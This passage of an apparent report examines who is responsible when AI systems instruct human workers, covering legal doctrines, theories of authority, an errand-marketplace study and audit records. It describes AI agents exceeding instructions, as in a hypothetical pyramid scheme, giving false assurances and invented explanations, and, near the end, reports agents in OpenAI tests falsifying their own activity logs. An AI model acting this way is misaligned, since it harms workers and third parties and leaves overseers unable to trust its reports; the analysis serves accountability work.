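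The best explanation may be that somebody profits from the risk and could have reduced it. Nobody benefits from losing a vehicle on Mars, but a company may save money through an arrangement in which its ignorance protects it from blame. Königs also doubted that responsibility gaps would be as harmful as people fear. For example, insurance could pay the injured tenant without a finding of fault. But the tenant would get no explanation, and the company would have little reason to change unless the premiums rose.

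Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp wanted to replace the idea of a responsibility gap with that of a control gap. In *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023), they argued that harm caused by a machine may be blameless, and that where it isn't, the blame falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. They thought the real problem was that a machine may have causal control over something dangerous but lack a responsible person's sensitivity to moral reasons. In their view, people should build machines so that the remaining risk is acceptable. In *Artificial Agents* (2024), they went further and called the concept of a responsibility gap incoherent.

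In the fire example, the control gap is that the system set the timetable without accounting for the danger of a flame in a building with no alarm. Identifying this gap is useful because the company could have found and fixed it before anyone was hurt. But the tenant still wants to know who is responsible for the harm. Someone has to decide which risks are acceptable and check that the system stays within those limits, so questions about responsibility also arise when the system is tested and approved. They are easier to answer then, because the people doing this work have more time and information than an operator on a roof.

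A deployer could also agree in advance to take responsibility. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens proposed that a person of sufficiently high standing accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Consent makes it less unfair to hold that person responsible for events they couldn't control. The condition about standing is important for AI systems that direct people, because without it a platform could easily put a similar clause in the terms that its lowest-paid workers accept with a click.

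Closing every responsibility gap would have serious drawbacks. Matthias observed that if a human expert could check each of a machine's decisions, nobody would need the machine. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) cites a related result by Braham and van Hees about certain group decisions: if a procedure leaves no gap and doesn't fragment responsibility, one person must be dictating the outcome. A company that wants software to plan thousands of errands will not want a manager to dictate each of them. According to *The Start Button Problem* (2025), no solution to the moral side of the problem yet has enough agreement to count as settled.

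### Innocent agency

English criminal law treats a person who unwittingly carries out someone else's crime as an innocent agent, and treats whoever used them as having committed the crime personally. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, illustrates this with the old case of Saunders and Archer. A man poisoned an apple and gave it to his wife, who ate some and handed it to their child. The child died. The court convicted the husband of murder, although his wife had performed the fatal act.

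Krook considers AI agents that hire people for errands that are each lawful but together amount to a crime. If the deployer intends the crime, the doctrine of innocent agency fits well, because the deployer has used first the software and then a person as tools. It makes little difference that one of these tools is a computer program. The deployer is guilty, and an operator who knew nothing about the crime goes free.

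The doctrine was meant to pass guilt from an unwitting person to the one who used them, so it works less well if nobody intended a crime. In one of Krook's scenarios, a deployer tells an agent to make lots of money, and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people to found a company and organise its meetings. The deployer is horrified to learn of it. The people it hired may be innocent, but there is no guilty person to hold responsible in their place, because software cannot have a guilty mind in law, the deployer did not intend the crime, and the developer did not foresee it.

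Krook discusses four other scenarios: a deployer who wants the crime, a deployer whom nobody can identify, a group of deployers who may each know only part of the plan, and a network of agents that instruct other agents. For all five scenarios, he asks whether the deployer, the AI agent, the developer and the operator would be liable. Of the 20 answers, he counts one clear yes, ten that depend on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine that amount to no. He concludes that there is a clear responsibility gap, but the count overstates it. Five of the nine negative answers concern the AI agent, which no court could convict, and one party's innocence doesn't mean that nobody else is guilty.

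In all five scenarios, the operator's liability depends on what they knew. If the agent has gone beyond its instructions, or if nobody can identify the deployer, the operator may be the only person a prosecutor has a realistic chance of convicting. Krook notes that the police might then have a strong incentive to find a way to hold the operator responsible.

Deployers can disappear. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) mentions owners who hide behind anonymous shell companies or die while their agents continue to run. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose that the law tie every action by an AI to a human principal, much as banks must identify their customers. They would create a new kind of company, run by AI systems but owned by identifiable people. The company's actions would have no legal effect without a digital certificate. This could help a prosecutor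 find the deployer in the pyramid scheme case, but it wouldn't show that the deployer had intended or foreseen the scheme.

### What workers on RentAHuman could know

RentAHuman is an errand marketplace where software can search for people by skill, location and price. Krook dates the site to 2025, but *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) reports that it launched in February 2026 and had 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. The platform later claimed more than 776,000, according to *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a JURIST article by an Iranian lawyer who signed up out of curiosity. He lists small and sometimes odd tasks, such as checking that a shop exists or finding a tree that looks thirsty and watering it.

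Mehta and Deshkumar, two independent researchers, downloaded all 303 task listings that were publicly visible on 20 February. The listings offered 12,049 places in total, since one listing can recruit hundreds of people. The site's server gives each poster an identifier that depends on how they connected. These identifiers show that 204 listings came through the ordinary website and 99, or 32.7%, through connections built for software. Of those 99, 52 came through an interface that any program with a key can use, and 47 through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools.

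A task posted through a programmatic channel was not necessarily written by an autonomous agent. A person can use a key directly, or approve each message that an AI model sends. Software can also operate an ordinary web browser, so the true share of programmatic posts may be higher than 32.7%. The share from autonomous agents could be higher or lower than that figure. The researchers found many other signs of automation. One account posted 20 tasks with a typical gap of 28 seconds between them, and some listings asked workers to send results to an address that only a program on the poster's own computer could use. These signs are good evidence of automation, but a simple script written by a person could produce them too.

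Workers had even less information. The site's field for poster type contained "human" for 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 from programmatic channels. Posters could also change their display names, and one account used three. A worker could see the task and the pay but could not reliably tell whether a person or a program had posted the listing. The listing did not reveal the task's larger purpose either. For example, several listings were for calls to a public library to confirm its opening hours, and workers who made them had no way of knowing what the answer was for.

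A listing's purpose could be unclear even to people who studied the listings, and a worker would then have had to guess it. One listing asked for someone to hand a cold Pepsi to a man called David outside a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. Krook presents it as typical of a site full of experiments and jokes, but both people who classified the listings for Mehta and Deshkumar marked it as relevant to security.

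The study also found abuse, including tasks that involved fraud, impersonation, gathering information about people or places, and faking popularity online. Seven simple screening rules would have flagged 52 listings with one false alarm, but the site did not appear to use any. Median pay across all listings was $25 per worker, and some workers may get nothing. One researcher applied for a harmless task, completed it as asked, and heard nothing more. The sample covers only about two weeks around the launch and records what posters asked for, which may differ a lot from what workers did.

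An instructed person's responsibility depends mainly on whether the task itself is dishonest or merely serves a dishonest plan. Someone who agrees to attend job interviews under another person's name knows about the deception, whoever is behind it. The lawyer in JURIST imagines an AI agent that monitors one person by asking different workers for small observations. Most of those workers would have a good claim to be innocent agents.

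### Strict liability

One way to fill the gap is strict liability, under which a party can be liable without intent or carelessness. Krook proposes it for deployers and operators where the risks of AI agents are common knowledge, and for developers whose agents cause large-scale harm to society. He would also make it an offence to knowingly bypass an AI model's safeguards.

He argues for holding deployers liable by analogy with the UK's Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of a dangerous animal liable for the damage it does, even if the keeper was not at fault. He concedes that liability would probably still depend partly on foreseeability, because a deployer may have no reason to think an agent dangerous until it misbehaves. He compares developers to chemical manufacturers, who face strict liability if their products poison a river. He also suggests following Australian law in judging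 a company's state of mind by its policies and systems, so that prosecutors need not find one guilty employee among thousands.

Krook gives no comparable argument for operators, and his discussion of them supports liability based on fault instead. An accomplice must at least know the essential facts of the crime, and in time courts may expect operators to take reasonable care, for instance by questioning a request to accept a huge transfer of money. Strict liability would remove the protection that innocent agency gives to people who could not have known. Strict liability is meant to encourage precautions and make the business that creates a risk bear its cost, but a person who earns $25 for an errand can do little except refuse, and cannot spread the cost of an accident over thousands of tasks as a deployer or a platform can.

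### Superior orders

Soldiers also act on instructions without seeing the whole plan, and international law limits when obedience excuses them. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, an order does not relieve a person of responsibility for a crime unless three conditions are met: the person was legally obliged to obey, the person did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so in practice the exception matters mainly for war crimes.

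The rule differs from innocent agency in the kind of ignorance it excuses. An innocent agent does not know the facts, like the mother who handed over the apple without knowing about the poison. A soldier who relies on superior orders may know what they are doing but not that it is illegal. The test of manifest unlawfulness limits this excuse to cases where an ordinary person could have failed to see that the order was illegal, so a soldier cannot claim to have thought it lawful to shoot prisoners.

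Few operators could use the exception even by analogy. Software has no rank or legal office, so a person who accepts an errand on RentAHuman has no legal obligation to obey the software. An employee usually has a duty to follow reasonable instructions, but owes that duty to the employer behind the software. The closest case would be a soldier whose commander has ordered them to follow a system's instructions. The legal obligation would come from the commander, who could also be responsible for giving that order.

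The test of manifest unlawfulness also works badly when a system divides a plan into small steps, because it depends on an unlawful order looking unlawful. An order to shoot prisoners does, but an instruction to note the colour of a parked car does not, even if it is part of a plan to kill the driver. The test would excuse an operator who followed that instruction, which is fair to the operator. But when a soldier is excused, prosecutors can normally turn to the officer who gave the order. If the order came from software, they have to look for a deployer or commander who knew enough to be guilty.

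The test is still useful for obviously criminal instructions, where it doesn't matter whether the instruction came from an officer, a manager or a program. An operator on a marketplace has less excuse for obeying than a soldier, who may be punished for refusing, because the operator usually loses only a fee.

### When it is fair to blame the operator

In practice, people may blame the operator before anyone asks these questions. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compared people who work with automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human may take the blame for a failure that they barely controlled, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot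 disconnected. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, who suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions, with little recent practice because the automation normally did the flying.

In 2004, a man who had lost his wife and two children in the Überlingen collision killed the air traffic controller who had been on duty. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four managers at the controller's company of negligent homicide. The controller had made serious mistakes, but the managers were responsible for the conditions in which he had to work alone that night.

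Directing systems are likely to create many moral crumple zones, because the operator is the person witnesses see and cameras record. The roofer in the earlier example held the torch, and an angry tenant may never have heard of the software. But the idea can excuse too much. An operator who knew about the harm or accepted an openly dishonest task deserves blame for that, however little of the plan they saw. A qualified roofer is also responsible for the ordinary precautions of the trade, such as keeping an extinguisher nearby, no matter who schedules the job.

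Wilful blindness is a harder case. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court described it as believing that a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. Krook suggests that operators who suspect a crime but adopt a "don't ask questions" approach may have a guilty mind through wilful blindness. Failing to ask is not enough by itself, because people often follow instructions without asking about them or suspecting anything. The operator must have actually suspected a crime, perhaps because the job paid far too much or the client insisted on secrecy, and chosen not to find out.

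How much blame an operator deserves depends partly on how the directing system answers questions. An operator who follows a terse instruction may have no reason to be suspicious. If they ask why and get an evasive answer, they know the system is withholding something, and it is harder to excuse them for going ahead with a task that already looked wrong. If the system evades every question, much of the blame shifts to the deployer that allowed it. An operator who asks and gets a convincing false reason can usually be excused, because they had no grounds to disbelieve it.

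Refusing must also have been a realistic choice. Losing a $25 fee is a weak excuse for helping with something that looks like a crime, but a worker who would lose their home along with their job has a better one. Others may deserve blame even when the operator does. A roofer who sees that the alarm is off and lights the torch anyway is partly responsible for the fire, and so is the company if it never checked whether its system would schedule the two jobs together.

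## Whether an AI system can have authority to instruct people

Operators asked to justify what they did will often reply that the system told them to do it. This is a good answer only if the instruction gave them a reason to act other than the fear of losing pay. A manager's instructions normally give employees such a reason, within limits. It is less clear whether software's instructions can, even if the software does the manager's job better.

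### Power and two kinds of authority

A directing system has power over operators if it can change what they do or what happens to them. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) describes three ways of exercising power: affecting people's interests, changing their options, and changing what they believe or want. A delivery app affects a driver's interests when it cuts their pay, changes their options when it stops offering them jobs, and changes what they believe or want when it shows them only one of several routes. Power also varies in how strongly it affects someone, how much of their life it covers, and how many people it reaches. Luna had a lot of power over a few people during their shifts, while a large platform may have less power over each worker but exercise it over hundreds of thousands.

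Having power over people doesn't give someone the right to instruct them, as the example of a mugger shows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes two kinds of authority that might give that right. A theoretical authority's judgment is a reason to believe something. A weather forecaster who predicts a storm gives a sailor a reason to believe that the sea will be rough, and the sailor may be foolish to ignore the forecast. A practical authority's directive is a reason to do something. A harbour master who closes the harbour gives the sailor a duty to stay in it, so leaving would be wrong even if the sea were calm.

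Most theorists think a practical authority's directive gives people a reason to act regardless of its content. If a manager tells an employee to put tins on the left-hand shelf, the employee should do so, and would have had just as much reason to use the right-hand shelf if told to. Many also think the directive replaces some of the employee's own reasons instead of being weighed against them. Even if the employee thinks the right-hand shelf is more convenient, the choice is no longer theirs. This replacement has limits. The encyclopedia suggests that a manager's directive might exclude an employee's doubts about efficiency but not the objection that the task is dangerous or immoral.

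A system may also have what philosophers call de facto authority, meaning people obey it because they believe it has the right to instruct them. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) treats this as a separate question from legitimacy, because some people may act as if an AI system has legitimate authority whether or not it does. Even complete obedience would therefore show only that operators accept the system's authority, perhaps mistakenly.

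### Raz's service conception

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asked what could justify subjecting one's own will to someone else's. His answer, the service conception, is that authorities earn their position by helping the people they direct to do what those people already have reason to do. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out the three claims at its centre:

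- According to the dependence thesis, authorities should base their directives mainly on reasons that already apply to the people they direct.
- The normal justification thesis concerns legitimacy. An authority is legitimate only if people would act better on the reasons that apply to them by following its directives than by trying to act on those reasons directly.
- Under the pre-emption thesis, a directive takes the place of the reasons that the authority should have considered in issuing it. Raz compared this to a court's judgment, which the losing side cannot reopen by repeating its arguments.

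Raz added an independence condition, which limits authority to matters where acting well is more important than deciding for oneself. An expert might choose a better spouse for someone than that person would, but most people would still want to make the choice themselves.

Placani illustrates the theory with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. The rule doesn't include a reason, and a member may not care about water toys. But she wants the marina to run well, and the board is better placed to manage it, so she has a reason to obey. Raz called rules like this opaque, because a full statement of the rule doesn't show what is good about obeying it. In this report's terms, the rule is terse rather than opaque, since the board could explain it. Raz's theory therefore allows an authority to give terse instructions.

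Nothing in the three theses requires an authority to be human or conscious. If a directing system helped its operators act on their own reasons better than they could alone, it would apparently pass the main test. But a system can work well for its deployer and still fail that test. Suppose warehouse software makes pickers walk so fast that the company fills more orders but the pickers hurt their backs. The software serves the company's reasons, only some of which the pickers share. By taking the job, the pickers agreed to collect goods efficiently, but not to be injured.

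Raz allowed authorities to pursue other interests to some extent, such as the needs of their own administration. He also accepted that his two conditions, normal justification and independence, are not always enough to make an authority legitimate. *The Role of Authority* goes further, arguing that being able to play the role of an authority is not enough to have authority. For example, a customer who knows more than the manager about stacking shelves does not thereby become the manager.

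### What an operator must know before deferring

Suppose a delivery driver must choose between two roads 100 times. The app picks the faster road 95 times, the driver would pick it 80 times, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would disagree about 23 times, and the app would be right in 19 of those cases. A driver who always follows the app gets 95 choices right. If the driver overrules the app whenever they disagree, the total falls to 80, and if the driver tosses a coin over each disagreement, it is about 87 or 88. Pre-emption is appealing because someone who knows only that they disagree with a better judge usually does worse by reopening the question.

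The calculation changes if the driver can recognise some of the app's mistakes. Suppose that in three of the four cases where only the driver is right, the driver can see that the app's road is closed. A driver who follows the app out of habit, but ignores it when the road is visibly closed, gets 98 choices right. Travis Quigley makes this kind of objection to Raz's account of the state, arguing that an automatic habit of obedience, which people can break when necessary, is likely to produce better results than excluding their own reasons altogether. But the driver's gain would disappear if the driver also broke the habit in three cases where the app was right.

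A follower of Raz could reply that the app's authority never covered closed roads. Either way, an operator should follow a good system most of the time while watching for obvious errors. The theories explain the exceptions differently, but this may matter little in practice.

The driver in this example also needs to know that the app is right 95% of the time. According to Placani, Raz requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Operators directed by an AI system therefore need good grounds for believing that it does better than they would on this kind of task, and that its instructions serve a goal they have reason to pursue. They also need to be able to recognise when an instruction concerns a matter they ought to decide for themselves.

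Placani doubts that people can usually know all of this. The prospect of better results may justify acting as if an authority were legitimate, but she argues that acting on an assumption is different from believing it. People may also be unable to compare the value of a better result with the value of making their own decision. What counts as a better result can also be too vague to settle. For example, a faster road with more dangerous junctions may be better or worse, depending on who is judging.

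Evasive answers make it harder for a driver to judge whether a navigation app is reliable, even if every instruction is right. The driver sees only the road they took, so they usually cannot tell whether the other would have been faster. If the app gives reasons the driver can check, such as a burst water main, the driver can build up evidence of how reliable it is. Over 20 checks, an app that is right only 70% of the time would pass them all less than once in 1,000 tries, while an app that is right 95% of the time would do so about 36% of the time. If the app answers every question with "this route is optimised for you", the driver cannot run these checks and may be no better at telling the two apps apart after a year than on the first day.

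The driver would also have trouble telling whose purposes the detour served. It might be meant to avoid the water main, or to bring the driver past a restaurant where the company wants more couriers waiting. Independent testing can replace some of the personal experience needed to judge a system, as it does for the pilots who obey TCAS. An operator who follows a system without either has no good grounds for trusting it, even if it deserves trust.

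### The minotaur argument

Military planners have often imagined future teams of people and machines as centaurs, with a human head on a machine's body. *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (Sparrow and Henschke, 2023) discusses this idea, which the defence analyst Paul Scharre introduced. One of his examples is an American gun that uses radar and a computer to shoot down incoming rockets and shells. The gun could work without supervision, but a human has to authorise it to engage particular targets.

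Sparrow and Henschke expect the opposite arrangement in much of land and naval warfare, because machines are better at cognitive tasks than physical ones. Robots struggle to recognise objects in unfamiliar surroundings, handle them, and cross mud, snow and sand, all of which human soldiers do with little conscious thought. Software can combine information from drones, satellites and cameras to find and rank targets almost immediately. The person who chooses the target is therefore easier to replace than the people who carry and load the shells. The success of drones can hide this difference, because an aircraft doesn't have to climb over rubble or pick anything up.

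Amazon's warehouses already work in a similar way. The software stores goods wherever this will save the most collection time, so workers could not find them without it. Sparrow and Henschke think that in an army, advice from software could become command without anyone formally deciding that it should. People tend to trust software too much once it has proved generally reliable, and a soldier whose headset marks a building as dangerous knows that the system has more information than they do. Once the software is good enough, anyone who ignores it risks other soldiers' lives, and its advice comes to have the force of an order.

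Sparrow and Henschke give several ethical reasons for letting AI systems command soldiers. Software that tracks where everyone is could prevent soldiers from firing on their own side. Commanders have a duty not to expose their troops to unnecessary danger, and faster targeting would give the enemy fewer chances to attack. A country fighting for a just cause also has strong moral reasons to field an effective army. A general who insisted on human command might have to explain to bereaved families why a worse decision-maker had been in charge.

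The argument depends on two claims about performance. The first is that machines plan better than they move. This described the technology of 2023, and it would become less persuasive if robots could reliably handle objects and cross rough ground. Andon Labs still had to hire people to stock its shelves in 2026, which fits the claim, but stocking a shop is weak evidence about what armies need. The second claim is that software would direct soldiers better than officers do. Sparrow and Henschke accept that this was not yet true of the highest levels of command. AI does well in wargames because it can play them repeatedly, but military simulations do not represent real weapons, terrain and populations accurately enough to prepare it for command in a real war.

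Sparrow and Henschke also raise ethical objections of their own. A machine might not care about the soldiers it commands, and might sacrifice them to clear the way for a more valuable robot. Sparrow and Henschke distinguish the fear that a machine would waste soldiers' lives from the belief that it should never risk them at all. Evidence that soldiers survive more often under a machine's command could address the fear but not the belief. The two writers connect this belief with Kant's principle that people must never treat others merely as means. A machine cannot easily show the respect that this principle demands.

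They reply that human commanders also use soldiers for larger purposes, and that soldiers consent to this when they enlist. They still think something may be wrong with giving machines the authority to send people to their deaths, because it seems to express the idea that machines are more important than humans, or at least better. They leave the conflict between respect for persons and saving lives unresolved. They add that if it is wrong to let machines tell people what to do, it is hard to see how letting machines kill people could be permissible.

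In Raz's terms, the minotaur argument is strongest when the soldiers share the system's objective. A soldier has a strong reason to follow an instruction that stops them shooting a comrade. It is harder to show that sacrificing one squad to save three others serves that squad, unless its members share the larger aim and would accept being sacrificed for it.

### Whether software has the standing to command

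Better performance may give people the wrong kind of reason to obey, as the philosopher Stephen Darwall argued against Raz in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011). Suppose a woman would save a lot of money if she did whatever her shrewd neighbour told her. She might be wise to listen to him, but he has no right to her obedience, and she does not wrong him if she disobeys.

*Law and the Second-Person Standpoint* (Darwall, 2007) distinguishes two kinds of reason with the example of someone standing on another person's foot. The victim can point out that it hurts, and the pain is a reason to move whether or not anyone mentions it. Or the victim can demand that the other person move. The reason this demand gives depends on the victim's standing to make it, and anyone who accepts that reason must also accept that the victim may complain if they don't move. For Darwall, one person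 has practical authority over another if the second has a reason of this kind to comply and is answerable to the first for doing so.

Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* gives the example of a sergeant who orders a private to do push-ups. If the order is valid, the private's reason to do them is that the sergeant has the authority to demand it, whatever the exercise achieves. A private who refuses makes a mistake and also wrongs the sergeant in some way.

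A directing system can easily give someone a reason to act by alerting them to a fact. If it alerts a shop assistant that a customer might slip on a wet floor, the assistant has a good reason to fetch a mop, and a warning sign would have given the same reason. It is much harder to see how the assistant could owe it to the system to mop the floor. If the assistant refuses, the employer and the customer may have a complaint, but it would be odd for the assistant to apologise to the system.

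Darwall's definition makes the person who receives a command answerable to the person who gives it. The definition does not explicitly make the commander answerable in return, but his wider view does, because it says such demands arise between persons who can hold one another responsible. Software can send a demand and record whether an operator obeyed, but nobody can meaningfully blame it for an unreasonable demand.

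One possible reply is that communities decide who has this standing. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* argues that an AI's rejection of a principle could count as reasonable if the prevailing norm is not to sanction the AI for rejecting it, and perhaps to sanction humans who ignore the rejection. By the same reasoning, an AI system could acquire the standing to command if people came to treat disobeying it as wrong. This may describe how such a practice would begin, but it doesn't show that it would be justified. Communities have given masters standing over slaves, and in a workplace the company that bought the software may set the norms.

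Others could reject Darwall's definition. Star and Delmas, in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, defend a minimal conception under which practical authority is normative authority in relation to action instead of belief. A very reliable system might more easily have authority in that sense, since the definition does not require operators to be answerable to it. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* leaves open whether authority requires the capacity for moral responsibility.

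Darwall convincingly objects to the idea that operators owe obedience to the software itself. His objection doesn't show that they should ignore its instructions, because they may owe compliance to an employer or have good reasons of their own to follow them. It does mean that anyone who reprimands an operator for refusing an instruction must be able to say whose legitimate demand the operator refused, and that naming the system is not enough.

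### Benign power without reasons

In the republican tradition of political philosophy, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the slave lives well only because the master allows it. Philosophers call this dependence domination, and Philip Pettit is its best-known modern theorist. On this view, laws are compatible with freedom if they come from deliberation that tracks the interests of the people who live under them.

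Sparrow and Henschke consider whether command by machines would always be arbitrary in this sense, because deliberation consists of giving reasons and machines cannot take part in that. The objection would apply even to a system whose instructions had all been good. If the system could cancel a worker's shifts without giving the worker a reason or a chance to object, the worker would depend on it continuing to behave well.

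They reply, as they do to the Kantian objection, that soldiers are arguably subject to the arbitrary power of their human superiors too. Their appeal to consent is weaker for many other operators, and even a soldier who enlisted to serve under officers may not have agreed to serve under software. David Hume compared people who supposedly consent to a government by remaining in the country to a man who was carried onto a ship and can escape the captain's orders only by jumping into the sea. Some workers who stay after their company installs a directing system are in a similar position, though others can find another job quite easily.

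Lazar rejects the republican ideal for a different reason. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), he argues that eliminating every possibility of domination is neither achievable nor desirable, and he prefers to reduce the risk of wrongful interference. He also thinks the ideal merges concerns about individual freedom, equality between people, and a community's control over its own affairs, which are easier to understand separately.

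The republican objection therefore applies equally to a human officer who refuses to explain an order and whom nobody can overrule. The claim that machines cannot give reasons also looks weaker now that a language model can answer questions and respond to objections, as Luna did. But a model takes part in an exchange of reasons only if its stated reasons affect what it instructs and a good objection can change the instruction. If it invents an explanation for a decision it won't reconsider, its instructions are as arbitrary as if it had given no explanation.

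### Explanations owed to the people under the system

Lazar's own objection starts from the premise that anyone who exercises power over others must justify what they use it for, how they use it, and who gave them the right to use it. Good results justify only the first, so the subjects of a kind and competent dictator still have a good reason to overthrow him. The legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz made the related criticism that Raz's test seems unable to deny legitimacy to rational, expert dictators. *The Limits of Razian Authority* finds this criticism stronger than the complaint that Raz set no limits on what an authority may order.

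Lazar argues that when the stakes are high and the powerful use computers to govern, the community must be able to find out whether they are doing so legitimately. He imagines a town that lets a computer appoint 100 residents at random as litter constables. The computer notifies them in secret and keeps no record. A constable then tells a passer-by to pick up litter that someone else dropped. If the constable had genuine authority, the instruction would be a reason to pick it up. But nobody can confirm the appointment, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give its constables any authority.

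To avoid this failure, those in power must be able to explain the rules and evidence behind their decisions, whether they treat similar cases alike, and who authorised them to decide. Lazar's example of a failure is Robodebt, an Australian government system that sent thousands of people notices to repay benefits. A court case revealed that it had calculated their debts by averaging their incomes, a rule that Lazar says it should not have applied. People could see the problem without understanding advanced machine learning once they knew which rule the system was using.

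Accuracy can matter more than explanation when people have other reasons to trust what they are following. Most patients would choose a drug that works for unknown reasons over an inferior drug that their doctor can explain. Lazar agrees, but points out that researchers can test the drug in controlled trials, that patients often have good reason to trust their doctors, and that doctors and patients usually want the same result. TCAS meets similar conditions, but systems that govern people often don't, especially when the organisation using them has different interests from the people they affect.

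Lazar also accepts that some secrecy is necessary. He thinks armies should explain their AI-assisted decisions to elected representatives in a secure setting, even though they cannot explain them to the enemy. He asks for explanations to be available when the community calls for them, and in many cases an explanation of the system as a whole would be enough. A deployer might therefore meet this duty even if an operator gets no answer during a shift, provided someone with the power to question the deployer could get one.

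His argument applies most strongly to systems that govern, which he defines as deciding, implementing and enforcing the norms of an institution. Luna's instructions about candles hardly qualify, but a platform that sets the rules for hundreds of thousands of workers and suspends those who break them qualifies much more clearly. Lazar thinks that consent has moral force only if people have a reasonable alternative, so the workers' acceptance of the platform's terms may not justify its authority over them.

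### Authority borrowed from the deployer

Many of these difficulties seem to disappear if the system has no authority of its own. On this view, which might be called the delegation view, all the authority belongs to the deployer, who can be blamed, questioned and sued. The software only passes that authority on, much as a letter can carry an order without having a right to command. Sparrow and Henschke describe a version of this arrangement in which human officers command an AI squad leader, which commands the soldiers in its squad, so people still command the army as a whole.

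The view is harder to apply when the deployer did not foresee an instruction and would have refused to give it. Suppose a property company tells its directing system to manage the upkeep of a building. To make room for a new boiler, the system tells the caretaker to shred boxes of old papers in the basement. The company never considered this instruction, and would have refused to give it because it needs the papers for a court case. The caretaker doesn't know about the case and shreds them.

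If the system could only transmit what the company wanted, this instruction had no authority, because the company wanted the opposite. The caretaker would have been obeying a mistake, like someone who acts on a letter with a crucial word missing. But the instruction looked like all the others, and the company had not read most of those either. To be sure an instruction had authority, the caretaker would have to check each one with the company, which would then have little use for the system.

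A more plausible version is that the company gave the system discretion over certain matters, as companies often do with human managers. An employee normally has a reason to follow a manager's instruction even if the director would have overruled it, because the director put the manager in charge of such matters. The caretaker likewise had a reason to clear the basement, and the company can't fairly discipline them for it. The company should have told the system about the court case or kept the papers out of the system's control.

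The example does not refute this version, but the system now does more than pass on orders, because its choice determines what the caretaker has reason to do. It has this role only because the company granted it, and the company can take it away. Darwall's objection is much weaker here, since the caretaker is answerable to the company. The company also has to answer for the grant itself, including how broad it was and whether anyone checked how the system was using it.

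Suppose the system next tells the caretaker to change the locks on a flat because the tenant is late with the rent. A landlord who has no right to lock a tenant out cannot delegate that right, so the instruction has no authority, even if the company would have approved of it. The caretaker should refuse if they can see what the instruction involves, because a manager's authority over building work doesn't require them to set aside objections about harming a tenant.

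An operator therefore needs to know who the deployer is, whether the deployer may instruct them, and which matters the deployer has left to the system. Evasion about any of these can be more serious than evasion about a task's purpose. The caretaker can reasonably clear a basement without being told about the boiler, as long as they know the company has put the system in charge of the basement. If the system won't identify who authorised it, the caretaker is in the same position as the passer-by who meets a secret constable.

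An anonymous poster on RentAHuman has no general authority over workers, so software cannot get such authority from the poster. A worker who accepts an errand may owe it to the poster to complete that errand, but any further instruction is a request that the worker is free to decline.

The delegation view can also hide how much power a system has. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes a system's formal authority from its practical influence, and points out that a deployer may grant narrow authority to software that can do much more. The system may have technical access beyond its permissions, or it may influence the people who have the right to decide. Written limits work only if procedures and technical controls enforce them. The property company could forbid its system to give instructions about tenants' locks, but the rule would not protect anyone if the system could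 still send such an instruction and the caretaker did not know about the rule.

Lazar suggests that a system very likely has power of its own if it can substantially affect someone, could have acted otherwise, and nobody else effectively controls it. A system that sends thousands of instructions an hour may meet these conditions even if every operator has a contract with the deployer. The deployer would still hold the authority, but nobody there would be exercising it over individual instructions. If the deployer cannot stop an instruction before the caretaker acts on it, its general approval of the system is weak evidence that it approves of that instruction, and the caretaker has more reason to check anything unusual with a person.

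## Records from which an outsider can reconstruct what happened

When the property company learns that its caretaker has shredded papers it needed in court, it will want to know how this happened, and the judge may too. The caretaker's responsibility depends partly on the exact wording of the AI system's instruction, and the company's depends on what it had told the system. People forget such details, and a language model may give a plausible but wrong account of them, so an outsider needs a record made at the time.

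### What an auditor needs to know about an instruction

The table lists seven things an auditor needs for each instruction, with invented details for the caretaker's case.

| What the auditor needs | The caretaker's case |
|---|---|
| The exact words and the time | "Shred the old papers in the basement", sent on Monday at 9:12 |
| The goal and the step in the plan | Install a new boiler; step 3 is to clear a space for it |
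| The information the system had | The boiler's size and a list of boxes, but nothing about the court case |
| Who received the instruction | The caretaker, who opened the message at 9:30 |
| What the operator asked, and the reply | The caretaker asked if anyone still needed the papers, and the system replied that nobody did |
| What the operator did | Shredded 14 boxes by 16:00 |
| Who could have stopped it | The building manager, who had access to the plan but received no alert |

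Any of these details can change the auditor's conclusion. If the system had a letter about the court case on file, the auditor will look for a fault in its planning. If the letter wasn't on file, the company failed to give the system the information it needed. The caretaker has a good excuse either way, because they asked a sensible question and got a false assurance. The manager could have stopped the work but had no reason to look at the plan that morning, so the company can hardly claim that a person was supervising the instruction.

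*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) proposes a similar record for important decisions about AI, including decisions that people base on a system's output. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision, and what happened afterwards. Every long-running agent would also have a named owner, a one-line purpose and an expiry date, because agents often keep working after the person who set them up has moved on. The agent must not write the record of its own actions. In July 2026, agents in tests at the AI developer OpenAI falsified their own activity logs.

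### Why ordinary logs miss the operator

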